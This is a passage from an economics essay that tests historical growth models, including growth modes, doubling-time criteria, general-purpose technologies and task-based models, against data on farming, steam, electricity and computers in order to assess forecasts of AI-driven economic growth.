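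The forecast would have been wrong about the date by a thousand years or so, and its growth rate would have been about four times too fast. A doubling time of 3.7 years requires growth of 21 percent a year. In its best period, from 1950 to 1973, world output grew at 4.9 percent a year and doubled in 14 or 15 years. Hanson's own estimate for industry, 6.3 years, is closer to the forecast, but it is the doubling time his curve is approaching, and world output has never doubled that fast. The forecast is still far better than another 909-year doubling, which the forecaster would have got by assuming that farming's growth rate would continue.

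With only one earlier transition to study, the forecaster also could not have known how much transitions vary. The figures for hunting come almost entirely from three population estimates spread over two million years. If 100,000 people had been alive at the start instead of 10,000, output would have doubled 3.3 fewer times under hunting, and the predicted takeover would move from 3230 to around 200 CE. The exercise also favors the model, because Hanson estimated farming's growth rate from data that run to 2000.

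A forecaster might have done better by looking for something small that was growing fast. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode exists on a small scale long before it affects total growth, and his candidate for the industrial mode is science. Between about 1650 and 1750, the number of scientific journals and societies doubled roughly every 30 years. From 1750 the number of journals doubled about every 15 years, while world output took around a century to double. But as Hanson says, activities that grow faster than the economy almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them, and nobody in 1700 could have told that science would be an exception.

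### Christiano's doubling test

Growth-mode models treat transitions as breaks, but a transition can still give plenty of warning. Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff tests for that warning by requiring a complete four-year doubling of output before the first one-year doubling. He applies the same rule at other speeds, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Applied to history, the rule is that whenever output doubles in n years, it should already have completed a doubling in 4n years or less.

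AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked this rule against a series based mostly on De Long's estimates. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE without first having doubled in 4,000 years or less, so the arrival of farming breaks the rule. An earlier doubling, between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, probably breaks it too, but the Industrial Revolution doesn't. The years after 1300 are an awkward case, because output doubled in 300 years after failing to double in the previous 1,200. AI Impacts didn't count this as a break because output had doubled fast enough somewhat earlier and then declined.

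AI Impacts later marked the spreadsheet behind this check as temporarily wrong, so the table below repeats the check with Roodman's series, given earlier. It assumes steady growth between the dates in the series. A ratio above four breaks the rule.

| Doubling that starts in | Years it took | Fastest earlier doubling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 1,160 | over 15,000 years | over 13 |
| 1700 | 128 | 395 years | 3.1 |
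| 1870 | 33 | 103 years | 3.1 |
| 1870, if output that year was a tenth lower | 30 | 123 years | 4.1 |

The two series give the same result for both transitions, but the Industrial Revolution falls only just short of a fast takeoff. If world output in 1870 was 10 percent lower than Roodman's figure, the ratio would rise above four and the Industrial Revolution would count as a fast takeoff. Estimates of world output in 1870 aren't reliable enough to rule out an error of that size.

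The result for farming depends on a period with hardly any data. To get from hunting's doubling time of 224,000 years to farming's 909 without breaking the rule, output would have had to double in about 56,000 years, then in 14,000, then in 3,500, for a total of 73,500 years of acceleration. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson argues for something like this, with growth speeding up smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago. He cites stone-tipped spears that are 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds suggest that human behaviour changed gradually, but they don't provide a growth rate. A smooth change also fits poorly with the sharp transition to farming in Hanson's own paper.

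By the same criterion, the transition that Hanson forecasts would be a fast takeoff. In his example, output in the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks, the transition is as smooth as the change to industry, and growth rises by only 6 percent of its previous rate in the first noticeable year. On those numbers, output would grow by only about half in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins.

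### Models of the escape from stagnation

Growth modes describe a change in the speed of growth without explaining it. Economists have also built structural models in which the change results from the choices of families and firms.

*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 2002) models an economy with two ways to produce the same goods. The old way needs land, workers and machines, while the new way needs only workers and machines. Each improves at a constant rate set in advance, 3.2 percent per 35-year generation for the old way and 51.8 percent for the new. At first the new way is so inefficient that no firm uses it. Whenever the old way improves, the population grows until wages are back where they started, so living standards stay flat. Eventually the new way becomes profitable at those wages. Workers and machines move to it, the fixed supply of land stops limiting growth, and income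 per person starts to grow at about 2 percent a year.

Growth changes abruptly in this model even though neither technology improves any faster than before. The date of the change depends on how inefficient the new technology is at the start. That technology improves by 51.8 percent per generation, so starting ten times further behind delays industrialisation by about 193 years, the time a tenfold improvement takes. A forecaster in 1700 couldn't have measured the efficiency of a technology that nobody was using. Hansen and Prescott chose the new technology's rate of improvement to match modern growth, so their model reproduces the transition but didn't predict it.

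Oded Galor and David Weil explained the timing through population and schooling in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000). In their model, technology changes so slowly for a long time that parents don't invest in schooling, and any extra income goes into having more children. But a larger population invents more, and faster technological change makes education more valuable, until parents begin to invest in it. Educated people then speed up technological change further. At first parents have more children and also educate them more, but later they choose to have fewer, better-educated children, and income per person rises steadily.

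Roodman considers Galor and Weil's model perhaps the most comprehensive account, since it covers stagnation, industrialisation and the fall in birth rates. Its economy generates its own acceleration, unlike Hansen and Prescott's. But Galor and Weil used general functions and diagrams rather than numbers fitted to a country, so the model gives no date to check. They also knew in advance which three phases they wanted it to produce.

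The fall in birth rates, which Open Philanthropy dates to about 1880, broke the loop in which more output led to more people and more ideas. If AI systems can do research, more output can again pay for more researchers.

In Roodman's view, Charles Jones went furthest in matching such a model to historical data. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) combines the idea equation described earlier with a fixed supply of land and families who decide how many children to have. Jones simulated the model from 25,000 BCE and compared the results with data on population and income per person. The simulation reproduces the thousands of years in which technology and population grew but living standards barely rose, the rapid growth in both population and income that followed, and the later fall in birth rates.

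In Jones's model, population growth and ideas alone don't produce the Industrial Revolution at the right time. He also has to raise the share of output that goes to inventors, which represents better property rights and other institutions that reward innovation. He concludes that this increase was arguably the most important single factor in the transition to modern growth. The model doesn't explain why the share rose, and Jones chose the share's path knowing what had happened. A forecaster in 1700 with his equations would still have needed to predict a century or two of changes in law and politics.

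Chance plays an even larger role in some other models. Roodman mentions one by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura in which an economy can settle at either a low or a high income, so whether it ever takes off can depend on luck.

### Land and growth in England

These theories disagree about what changed and when, so measurements from England, where industrialisation began, are useful. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity for every decade from 1250 to 1860. Its main data are the population and the real wages of unskilled building workers, which are among the best-recorded economic figures for such a long period.

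The method relies on land being fixed. When more people work the same land, each extra worker adds less, and wages fall. In its simplest form:

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log workers

α measures how strongly crowding reduces wages. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it from the Black Death of 1348, because the plague killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to wages. From the changes between the 1340s and the 1360s, they put α at 0.70, so 1 percent more workers meant wages about 0.7 percent lower. With α known, any wage change that population can't explain counts as a change in productivity.

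Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose a great deal. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels. More than three centuries had passed with no lasting gain in productivity. Then wages began to rise along with population, instead of falling as it grew.

The most likely date for this break is 1600. In the simple version of the model, there is a 59 percent chance that it came before the Civil War of the 1640s and a 73 percent chance that it came before 1680. The fuller version adds capital, plagues and the effect of wages on population growth. It gives productivity growth of zero before 1600, 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860.

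On these estimates, England's productivity growth changed pace twice, and the first change came long before the factories. The estimates don't refute a smooth acceleration. World population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4 percent per decade, and Bouscasse and colleagues note that the English data can't distinguish such slow growth from none. Bouscasse and colleagues also estimated only the first date from the data. They fixed the second at 1810 in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution.

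The paper's most striking result for AI concerns land. The fuller version describes output like this:

output = productivity × land^α × capital^β × labour^(1 − α − β)

In this version, α is the percentage by which output would rise with 1 percent more land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate it at 0.54 before industrialisation. They let the exponents change from the 1760s and infer the changes from land rents and the capital stock. England's workforce and capital grew rapidly after 1760. If land had mattered as much as before, competition for it should have driven rents up steeply, but they rose only modestly. The estimated α therefore falls to 0.29 by 1860.

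If the number of workers and the amount of capital both double on the same land, output per worker falls by 31 percent when α is 0.54, but by only 18 percent when α is 0.29. With a lower α, less productivity growth is therefore needed to explain why wages rose. When Bouscasse and colleagues hold α constant, productivity in the early industrial period has to grow by 16 percent per decade, compared with 5 percent when they let α fall.

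Some researchers attribute the change to steam engines and coal. Earlier economies got most of their energy from people, animals and firewood, all of which needed land for food, fodder or trees. England and Wales used 169 petajoules of energy in 1700 and 1,835 in 1850, and coal supplied almost all of the increase.

This supports the idea that growth sped up because the economy found a way around its scarcest input, but the estimate has weaknesses as evidence. Coal already supplied about half of the energy in 1700 and 61 percent in 1750, so a large part of the move away from land came before the date when α can change in the model. Bouscasse and colleagues had no systematic data on rents and capital before 1760, so they would have missed a decline that began earlier. Imported cotton and food also reduced the need for English land, independently of steam.

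The split between productivity and structural change is also partly a matter of accounting. The version with a constant α counts the steam engine's effect as productivity growth, while the version where α can vary counts most of it as a fall in α. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of label depends on how detailed a model one wants. Neither version shows what would have happened without the engine.

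The model also could not have predicted the change. An economist in 1760 who knew that α was 0.54 and that productivity grew by 2 percent per decade would have used the model to forecast long-run population growth of 3.7 percent per decade (productivity growth divided by α) and no further rise in wages. In fact, the population grew much faster, and wages rose sharply after 1800. To foresee that, the economist would have had to know that α was about to fall, which Bouscasse and colleagues learned from land rents after 1760.

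### From land to labour

The same argument might apply to AI. In a modern economy the scarce input is labour, because people can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI substituted for labour as coal did for land, growth could speed up again.

A simple calculation shows how far the comparison goes. Suppose output depends on capital and labour, the workforce is constant, and people invest a steady share of their income. Long-run growth is then:

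growth rate = productivity growth ÷ labour's exponent

With productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year and a labour exponent of 0.6, the economy grows at 2 percent. England's land exponent fell by nearly half in a century. If labour's exponent halved to 0.3, growth would rise to 4 percent, which would be a historic change but far from an explosion. Growth of 20 percent would require an exponent of 0.06, so machines would have to take over nine tenths of labour's role. The limit disappears completely only when the exponent reaches zero, and output can then grow as fast as people or machines can build more machines.

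The calculation keeps productivity growth fixed, but AI that did research could raise it. The calculation also assumes that labour's importance falls smoothly as machines improve. If the remaining human tasks limit total output, they may take a larger share of income as everything else becomes cheap, and growth would speed up much later.

England also shows that when one bottleneck eases, another can limit growth. Once land mattered less, the economy depended more on capital and labour, and labour's exponent rose from 0.23 to 0.36. Growth settled at a higher rate instead of continuing to accelerate, because workers were still scarce. An economy that no longer needed human labour might run short of energy, minerals or time for experiments. Labour is also harder to replace than land was. Coal replaced land mainly as a source of energy, whereas people do thousands of different jobs, some of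 which customers may want a person to do.

Growth can also speed up without such substitution. Hanson estimates that the change to farming multiplied the growth rate by more than 200, even though farmers depended on land as much as anyone before them.

The English case suggests what to measure. While α was falling, rents rose far less than an observer would have expected from the growth of population and capital. The equivalent for AI would be a steep fall in labour's share of income, both in the companies that use AI and across the whole supply chain, from chip factories to power stations. Labour's share has not fallen much so far in the 2020s. In England, the change was visible in rents only as it happened, so even a clear fall in labour's share might give little advance warning.

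## Did steam, electricity and computers raise growth as the models imply?

England's move from land to coal took centuries and involved many inventions. An AI takeoff would start from a single technology, so its closest precedents may be steam, electricity and computers. Economists disagree about which other technologies count as general-purpose. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou cite a survey of eleven published lists, and only these three appear on all of them.

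### A slump before the gain

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory of general-purpose technologies in 1995. They argued that improvements in such a technology and in its uses encourage each other. A better engine makes it worthwhile to invent machines that use it, and more machines give engine builders a larger market, and so a reason to improve the engine. But engine builders don't collect the full benefit that a better engine brings to machine makers, and the same is true in reverse. Both therefore invest less than would be best for the economy.

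Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg added a prediction about timing in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998). In their model, a new technology does little for the economy until firms have developed enough inputs to go with it. At first, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall because people are developing those inputs instead of making goods, and fast growth comes later.

Suppose 100 workers each make one unit of goods a year, and ten of them leave to develop equipment for a new kind of engine. Output falls to 90. Years later the equipment is ready, the ten return, and each worker makes 1.3 units a year. Output is then 130, 44 percent above the low point, although the technology raised each worker's output by only 30 percent.

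Ristuccia and Solomou point out that some models of general-purpose technologies have no early slump. All the models have an eventual rise in productivity, so the slump and the rise need separate tests.

### Steam

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient one in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives these figures for Britain. The costs are not adjusted for inflation and are mostly for a textile mill near Manchester.

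| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 (cost for 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 |

Steam took 61 years from Watt's patent to equal water as a source of power. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. Newcomen's engines needed about 30 pounds of coal for work that a high-pressure engine could do with five pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and two in the early twentieth. High pressure required stronger boilers, so high-pressure engines became economical for textile mills only in the 1840s. Even in 1870, almost half of all steam power was used in mining and cotton.

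Crafts uses growth accounting to estimate steam's effect on growth. He multiplies the growth of steam power per worker by steam's share of national income, then adds the savings from cheaper power. Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year and stationary engines accounted for 1.2 percent of national income, so extra engines added 0.06 percentage points a year to growth. Falling costs added another 0.06. He treats railways the same way.

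| Period | Stationary engines (points a year) | Railways (points a year) | Total (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The theory correctly predicts an eventual gain, but there is no sign of the early slump it also predicts. British total factor productivity didn't grow between 1760 and 1780, then grew by 0.3 percent a year until 1831 and by 0.75 percent a year from then until 1873. In 1830 steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the capital stock, which was probably too little to hold back the whole economy.

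Crafts's figures leave out spillovers, meaning gains in other industries that don't show up in steam's own costs or profits. Spillovers seem to have been small before 1850, since inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. They may have been larger afterwards. The Corliss engine, which first ran in Britain in 1861, delivered smoother power and used less fuel. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, study its role in the United States, where water power had tied factories to suitable rivers and steam let them move to cities. Counting spillovers would make steam's contribution larger, but most of the increase would come in the late nineteenth century, when it was already highest.

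### Electricity

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came from unit drive, which gives every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter buildings and switch off idle machines. Warren Devine described this change in 1983. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920, nearly forty years after the Pearl Street power station opened.

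TFP in American manufacturing grew by 0.5 percent a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.3 percent a year in the following decade. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) estimates that electricity contributed 0.98 percentage points a year to American growth in the 1920s, nearly half of the growth in GDP per person. About 0.7 points of this came from spillovers, mainly the redesign of factories.

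The spillover figure comes from a study by Paul David and Gavin Wright, who found that TFP growth accelerated more in industries that adopted unit drive more widely. The motors may not have caused all of the difference, because well-run industries could have adopted both motors and better working methods. David and Wright also point to new limits on immigration, which made labour scarcer and gave employers another reason to use less of it.

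Ristuccia and Solomou tested the theory in five countries before the Second World War. Britain, France, Germany and Japan electrified their factories along similar paths, well behind the United States, so under the theory we would expect them to have similar gains, but their gains differed widely. Trend productivity growth rose between the wars in Britain and, less clearly, in Japan. In France it doubled in the 1920s and stalled in the 1930s. In Germany it rose from 2.1 to 2.8 percent a year, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

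Britain also gained too early to fit the theory. Its productivity growth picked up in the 1920s, when its factories used about as much electricity per worker as American factories had in 1907, more than a decade before the American surge. The theory could still account for Germany if its gain came after the data end in 1938, since the other four countries only reached the American level of 1920 in the mid-1930s. But if a country has to reach that level before it benefits, Britain's early gain is even harder to explain.

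Ristuccia and Solomou compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. The correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in labour productivity was 0.22, so differences in the growth of electricity use account for about 5 percent of the differences in productivity growth. This is a poor test because the period is only five years long and includes a depression, while the benefits of electricity supposedly take decades to appear. Still, the result does not support the idea that electricity raised productivity in most industries as it spread.

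Petralia (2018) is more favourable to the theory. Using census data and the locations of American patents, he finds that the spread of electrical inventions raised income per person and growth. However, comparing places can overstate the national gain if some places grew by attracting business from others.

The evidence for an early slump is also mixed. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that American productivity growth tended to be lower in the electrical and computer eras than at other times. But labour productivity in American manufacturing grew 1.9 percent a year from 1900 to 1913, compared with 0.85 percent from 1889 to 1900. Ristuccia and Solomou attribute most of that increase to long business cycles, which could hide a slump as easily as create the appearance of one.

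### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. The table uses growth accounts by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, as Crafts reports them, and includes software and communications equipment along with computers.

| American business outside farming | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
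|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth a year | 1.36% | 1.54% | 2.43% |
| Computers' contribution (points a year) | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Computers' share of the growth | 50% | 56% | 74% |

Computers were already contributing more to growth when Solow wrote than steam ever did. Part of the difference arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done this for steam engines. Judging by Crafts's figures, the adjustment adds nearly 0.2 points to the computer total. Even without it, computers in 1974–90 would have contributed more than steam's peak of 0.38 points. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon.

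The accounts don't show how much slower growth would have been without computers, because firms would have bought other equipment instead, which would also have raised output. The steam and electricity figures have the same limitation.

Productivity growth finally sped up in the late 1990s. The annual rate was 0.89 percentage points higher in 1996–2001 than in 1991–95, and computers' contribution rose by 0.92 points, enough to account for the whole increase. But the revival lasted only about a decade. Between 2005 and 2019, American labour productivity grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year, even though smartphones and cloud computing were spreading. The theory allows a technology's effect to fade but doesn't predict how long it will last.

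An early slump fits computers better than it fits steam, though not perfectly. Gordon (2022) dates the slowdown in American productivity to the late 1960s, but Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the computer era to 1971. Large computers were already in use when the slowdown began, but they were a very small part of the economy.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson attribute weak early growth partly to mismeasurement. Firms that adopt a new technology spend heavily on training, software and reorganisation, and statisticians miss much of this investment. In the example of the 100 workers, national accounts would record a fall in output from 100 to 90, but they would show no fall if they counted the new equipment as output. Later, the equipment helps produce goods that the accounts do count, so productivity seems to rise faster than it does. Measured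 productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, first dipping below its true path and then catching up.

"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that counting the hidden investment linked to computers would put the level of American TFP in 2017 about 16 percent above the official figure. On that estimate, the official figures still understated TFP 46 years after the first microprocessor.

The J-curve can be used to excuse any period of slow growth, so a test of it has to look at how fast hidden investment is growing. If firms put the same share of output into hidden investment every year, measured and true output grow at the same rate. That share would have to rise by about ten percentage points to hide one percentage point of growth a year for ten years. Slow growth without such a rise would count against the J-curve. So would a long period in which hidden investment levelled off and measured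 growth did not pick up.

By this standard, the J-curve can't explain the whole slowdown of 1974–90. Labour productivity had grown by about 2.8 percent a year in the 25 years before 1973. If it had kept growing at that rate without showing up in the statistics, unrecorded investment would have had to rise from almost nothing to about a fifth of all output by 1990. Computers, software and communications equipment together earned only 3.3 percent of income in those years.

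### How long the gains took

The interval between a technology's arrival and its effect on productivity depends on what counts as its arrival.

| Technology and start of its surge | Starting point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, about 1850 | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | 138 |
| Steam, about 1850 | Watt's patent, 1769 | 81 |
| Electricity, 1919 | Pearl Street power station, 1882 | 37 |
| Electricity, 1919 | One percent of horsepower in the median industry, 1894 | 25 |
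| Computers, 1996 | Prediction of the presidential election, 1952 | 44 |
| Computers, 1996 | First microprocessor, 1971 | 25 |

The wait for faster growth gets shorter with each technology if steam starts with Watt's patent, electricity with the Pearl Street power station and computers with the microprocessor. If computers start in 1952 instead, they took longer than electricity. With Jovanovic and Rousseau's start dates of 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers, both took 25 years.

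A forecaster in 1971 could have used the waits of 81 years for steam and 37 years for electricity to predict when computers would raise growth. Repeating electricity's wait gives 2008. Shortening the wait by the same proportion again gives 17 years, or 1988. The revival came between those dates. That is a fair result for such a simple method, but the forecaster would also have had to know that computers belonged in the same class as steam and electricity.

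David came closer to making a forecast. In 1990 he argued that computers resembled early electric motors, and that weak productivity growth was no reason to expect them to fail. Productivity growth picked up about six years later, though he had not said when this would happen or by how much. In a feature comparing AI with all three technologies, the IMF (2025) also concluded that AI's full economic effect would take time.

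Technologies also take time to reach other countries. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer ones. A takeoff in world output could therefore come well after a surge in the leading country's output.

### A low forecast for steam

Some economists expect AI to have little effect on growth, and their method can face the same historical test. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the published version of a 2024 paper, uses this rule:

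TFP gain = share of the economy in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

If AI cut costs by 20 percent in tasks worth 5 percent of GDP, TFP would rise by 1 percent. Acemoglu uses his own estimates of the tasks and savings to forecast a TFP gain of at most 0.66 percent over ten years.

Nobody seems to have tested his full procedure on older technologies, but economic historians have used much the same rule since Robert Fogel's 1964 study of American railways. They call the result a social saving, meaning the resources a new technology frees compared with the next best alternative. *Social Savings as a Measure of the Contribution of a New Technology* (Crafts, 2004) shows that a railway's social saving, as a share of GDP, equals the percentage rise in the industry's TFP multiplied by the industry's output as a share of GDP.

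Published estimates suggest that steam had added little to the British economy by 1800. Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that without Watt's engine, national income that year would have been about 0.1 percent lower. Crafts puts the saving from the whole fall in steam's cost between 1760 and 1800 at 0.2 percent of GDP. A forecaster in 1800 who expected similarly small gains would have been about right until 1830, because steam added almost nothing to total factor productivity before then.

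The forecast would have failed badly over a longer period. Crafts's yearly estimates imply that steam raised British TFP by about 9 percent between 1800 and 1910, more than forty times the saving in the previous forty years. Extra engines and railway capital raised output per worker by about another 11 percent, but the rule is designed to exclude that gain.

A bolder forecaster might have assumed that steam would replace every waterwheel and windmill in Britain, with the same saving per horsepower. This would have raised the forecast to about 1 percent, which was still far too low. Britain used 58 times as much power in 1907 as in 1800, and the money cost of a steam horsepower fell by another four fifths. The forecast would also have missed railways, which didn't exist in 1800 and supplied more than half of steam's TFP gain.

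The rule works much better with the right inputs. In the late 1990s, Americans spent 2.4 percent of GDP a year on information technology, and its price fell by 16.7 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.4 percentage points a year, or about 4 percent over a decade, which is six times Acemoglu's forecast for AI. But a forecaster would have had to predict both the spending and the fall in prices.

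The rule can give the wrong answer even with correct inputs, because it assumes that the rest of the economy already uses its resources efficiently. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) show in *Growth Off the Rails* that this was not true of nineteenth-century American manufacturing, where an extra dollar spent on materials, labour or capital typically produced more than a dollar of output. Many places were therefore producing too little, and railways helped them expand.

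Fogel estimated that removing the railways in 1890 would have reduced output by 2.7 percent. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add a loss of 5.5 percent from lower production elsewhere, which roughly triples the total. If lower immigration had also made the population smaller, they estimate a productivity loss of 27 percent. That figure measures the whole country's surplus, so part of it reflects a smaller population rather than poorer people. Their results also depend on how well old census data capture the gap between what inputs cost and what they produced.

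Estimates of social savings can also be too high. Fogel's method assumes that people would have shipped just as much freight without railways, whatever it cost. Crafts suggests that a more realistic assumption would cut such estimates roughly in half.

Electricity may offer the most useful warning for AI forecasts. In the 1920s, cheaper electricity and electrical machinery added only about 0.05 points a year to American TFP, or half a percent over the decade, while factory redesign added about 7 percent. An economist who had measured only the savings from replacing a steam engine with a motor would have missed most of the gain. Many of the studies behind current AI forecasts measure how people perform their existing tasks with AI's help, so they could miss the same kind of gain.

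*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects instead that the rule leaves out AI's effect on research, which could double productivity growth. Steam's spillovers were small before 1850, so its record in that period gives this objection little support.

### Scores for direction, size and timing

| Model | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual gain from a general-purpose technology | Right for steam and computers, mixed for electricity | No forecast | Decades, with no date |
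| Early slump | No sign for steam, unclear for electricity, partly right for computers | No forecast | The computer-era slowdown began slightly too early |
| J-curve | Plausible for computers, untested for steam and electricity | Too small to explain all of the 1974–90 slowdown | No date for the recovery |
| Acemoglu's rule, used in 1800 | Right | Good until 1830, far too low by 1910 | No forecast of when use would spread |

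These scores favor the theory of general-purpose technologies, because economists chose the three examples after seeing their effects. In 1800 steam engines mostly pumped water out of mines and drove a few mills. Ristuccia and Solomou argue that steam took about 150 years to become general-purpose. A forecaster in 1800 would have had no good reason to apply the theory to steam rather than to canals or waterwheels.

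Ristuccia and Solomou conclude that the theory amounts to little more than the idea that big technological changes have big effects. That seems too harsh, since the history of electrification shows a specific reason for delay. Owners had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit of electricity, and an observer in 1910 could have counted how many had done so. A similar count of firms that have reorganised their work around AI may be a better guide to timing than the average delay for earlier technologies.

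## Why did vastly cheaper computing leave growth near 2 percent?

A modern desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American income per person grew by about 2 percent a year both before and during that improvement. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks what someone in 1970 would have forecast if told that computing would soon become 100 million times cheaper. Many people would probably have expected explosive economic growth. Task-based models offer a reason why that forecast would have failed, and the same reasoning leads some of their authors to expect a slow AI takeoff.

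### Machines, workers and essential tasks

Joseph Zeira began this line of work in 1998, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in 2019. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) gives two insights from the 2019 paper. The first is that AI continues more than 200 years of automation, in which looms, steam engines, electric power and computers took over tasks from people. The second is that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

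In the 2019 model, machines and people never get better at any given task. Growth comes from machines taking over more tasks, at a pace the modeller chooses. Bottlenecks can hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research.

Jones and Tonetti let machines and people improve at different rates on each task. Their equation for total output is, in simplified form:

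Y = Z × (sum over all tasks of α × (task output)^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here α is a task's importance, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and Z covers improvements that affect all tasks at once. When σ is below one, the exponent on task output is negative. Even infinite output of one task would only shrink its term in the sum to zero, so the other tasks would still limit total output as weak links.

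Machines or workers can do each task, and a firm uses machines when:

machine productivity ÷ machine rent ≥ worker productivity ÷ wage

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and processes 60 invoices in that time, so each invoice costs 50 cents. A machine that rents for $100 an hour matches that cost once it can process 200 invoices an hour. Switching at that point saves the firm nothing. If the machine later improves to 2,000 invoices an hour, each costs 5 cents, while the bookkeeper would probably still be processing about 60 an hour. Gradual switching therefore adds nothing to growth by itself. Automation matters for growth because it moves work from people to machines, which improve much faster.

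It also lets workers concentrate on the tasks that remain, which are the ones holding output back. If people don't improve at their tasks, Z is constant and capital earns a steady share of income, output per worker grows at this rate:

growth rate = automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With an automation rate of 1.7 percent and a σ of 0.3, growth is 2.4 percent a year. Better machines affect growth only through how many new tasks they become cheap enough to do. Growth would stay steady even if computers became 100 million times better, as long as the automation rate stayed the same.

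### The value of infinitely good computers

The model also puts a limit on how much computers could add if they never took over any new tasks. Call the share of income that their current tasks earn s. In the model, s is also those tasks' share of the sum in the output equation. If computers became infinitely productive, that part of the sum would vanish and leave 1 − s of the original. Applying the outer exponent gives:

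new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In American private business, computers and related equipment earned about 3.7 percent of income before the boom of the late 1990s, 4.3 percent at its height and 3.0 percent more recently. With a round figure of 4 percent for that share and Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, infinitely good computers would raise output by 1.8 percent. Other modellers use a higher σ, which means that tasks can replace one another more easily. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.67 for calibrated models of AI-driven growth, and Davidson's best guess implies a value at the top of that range. With σ at two thirds, the gain is 8.5 percent, which spread over half a century adds less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

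The table gives the rise in total output for several values of s and σ.

| Share of income earned by the improved tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (roughly computing) | 1.0% | 1.8% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| 33% (half of all labour income) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 125% |
| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 300% |
| 95% | 111% | 261% | 1,900% | 39,900% |

The second row is Jones and Tonetti's illustration of AI that does all cognitive work infinitely well. They assume that cognitive work earns half of labour's income.

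The table's forecasts for computing are all small. A forecaster in 1970 would have been right to rule out an explosion using either Davidson's value or 0.3, so the computer era barely helps to choose between them. The choice matters much more for AI that can do 95 percent of the economy's work, where the two values give outputs that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The computer era does count against values of σ well above one. If σ were 1.5 and computing had started with 4 percent of income, a 100-million-fold improvement in computing would have raised output more than 7,000-fold. If computing had started with 1 percent, which may be closer to its actual share in the early 1970s, output would still have risen about 180-fold.

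Jones and Tonetti take the fall in computing's share of income as further evidence that σ is below one, since the quantity of computing rose sharply over the same period. The direction of the fall supports them, but its size doesn't determine σ. Suppose, for illustration, that computing grew a thousandfold relative to total output while its share fell from 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If computers had kept to the same tasks, this would imply a σ of about 0.95, whereas a σ of 0.3 would have reduced the share by a factor of ten million. The model can still fit the data with a σ of 0.3 because computers kept taking over new tasks, each of which added to computing's income. But then the share depends on both σ and how fast computers spread to new tasks, so it can't be used to estimate either one alone.

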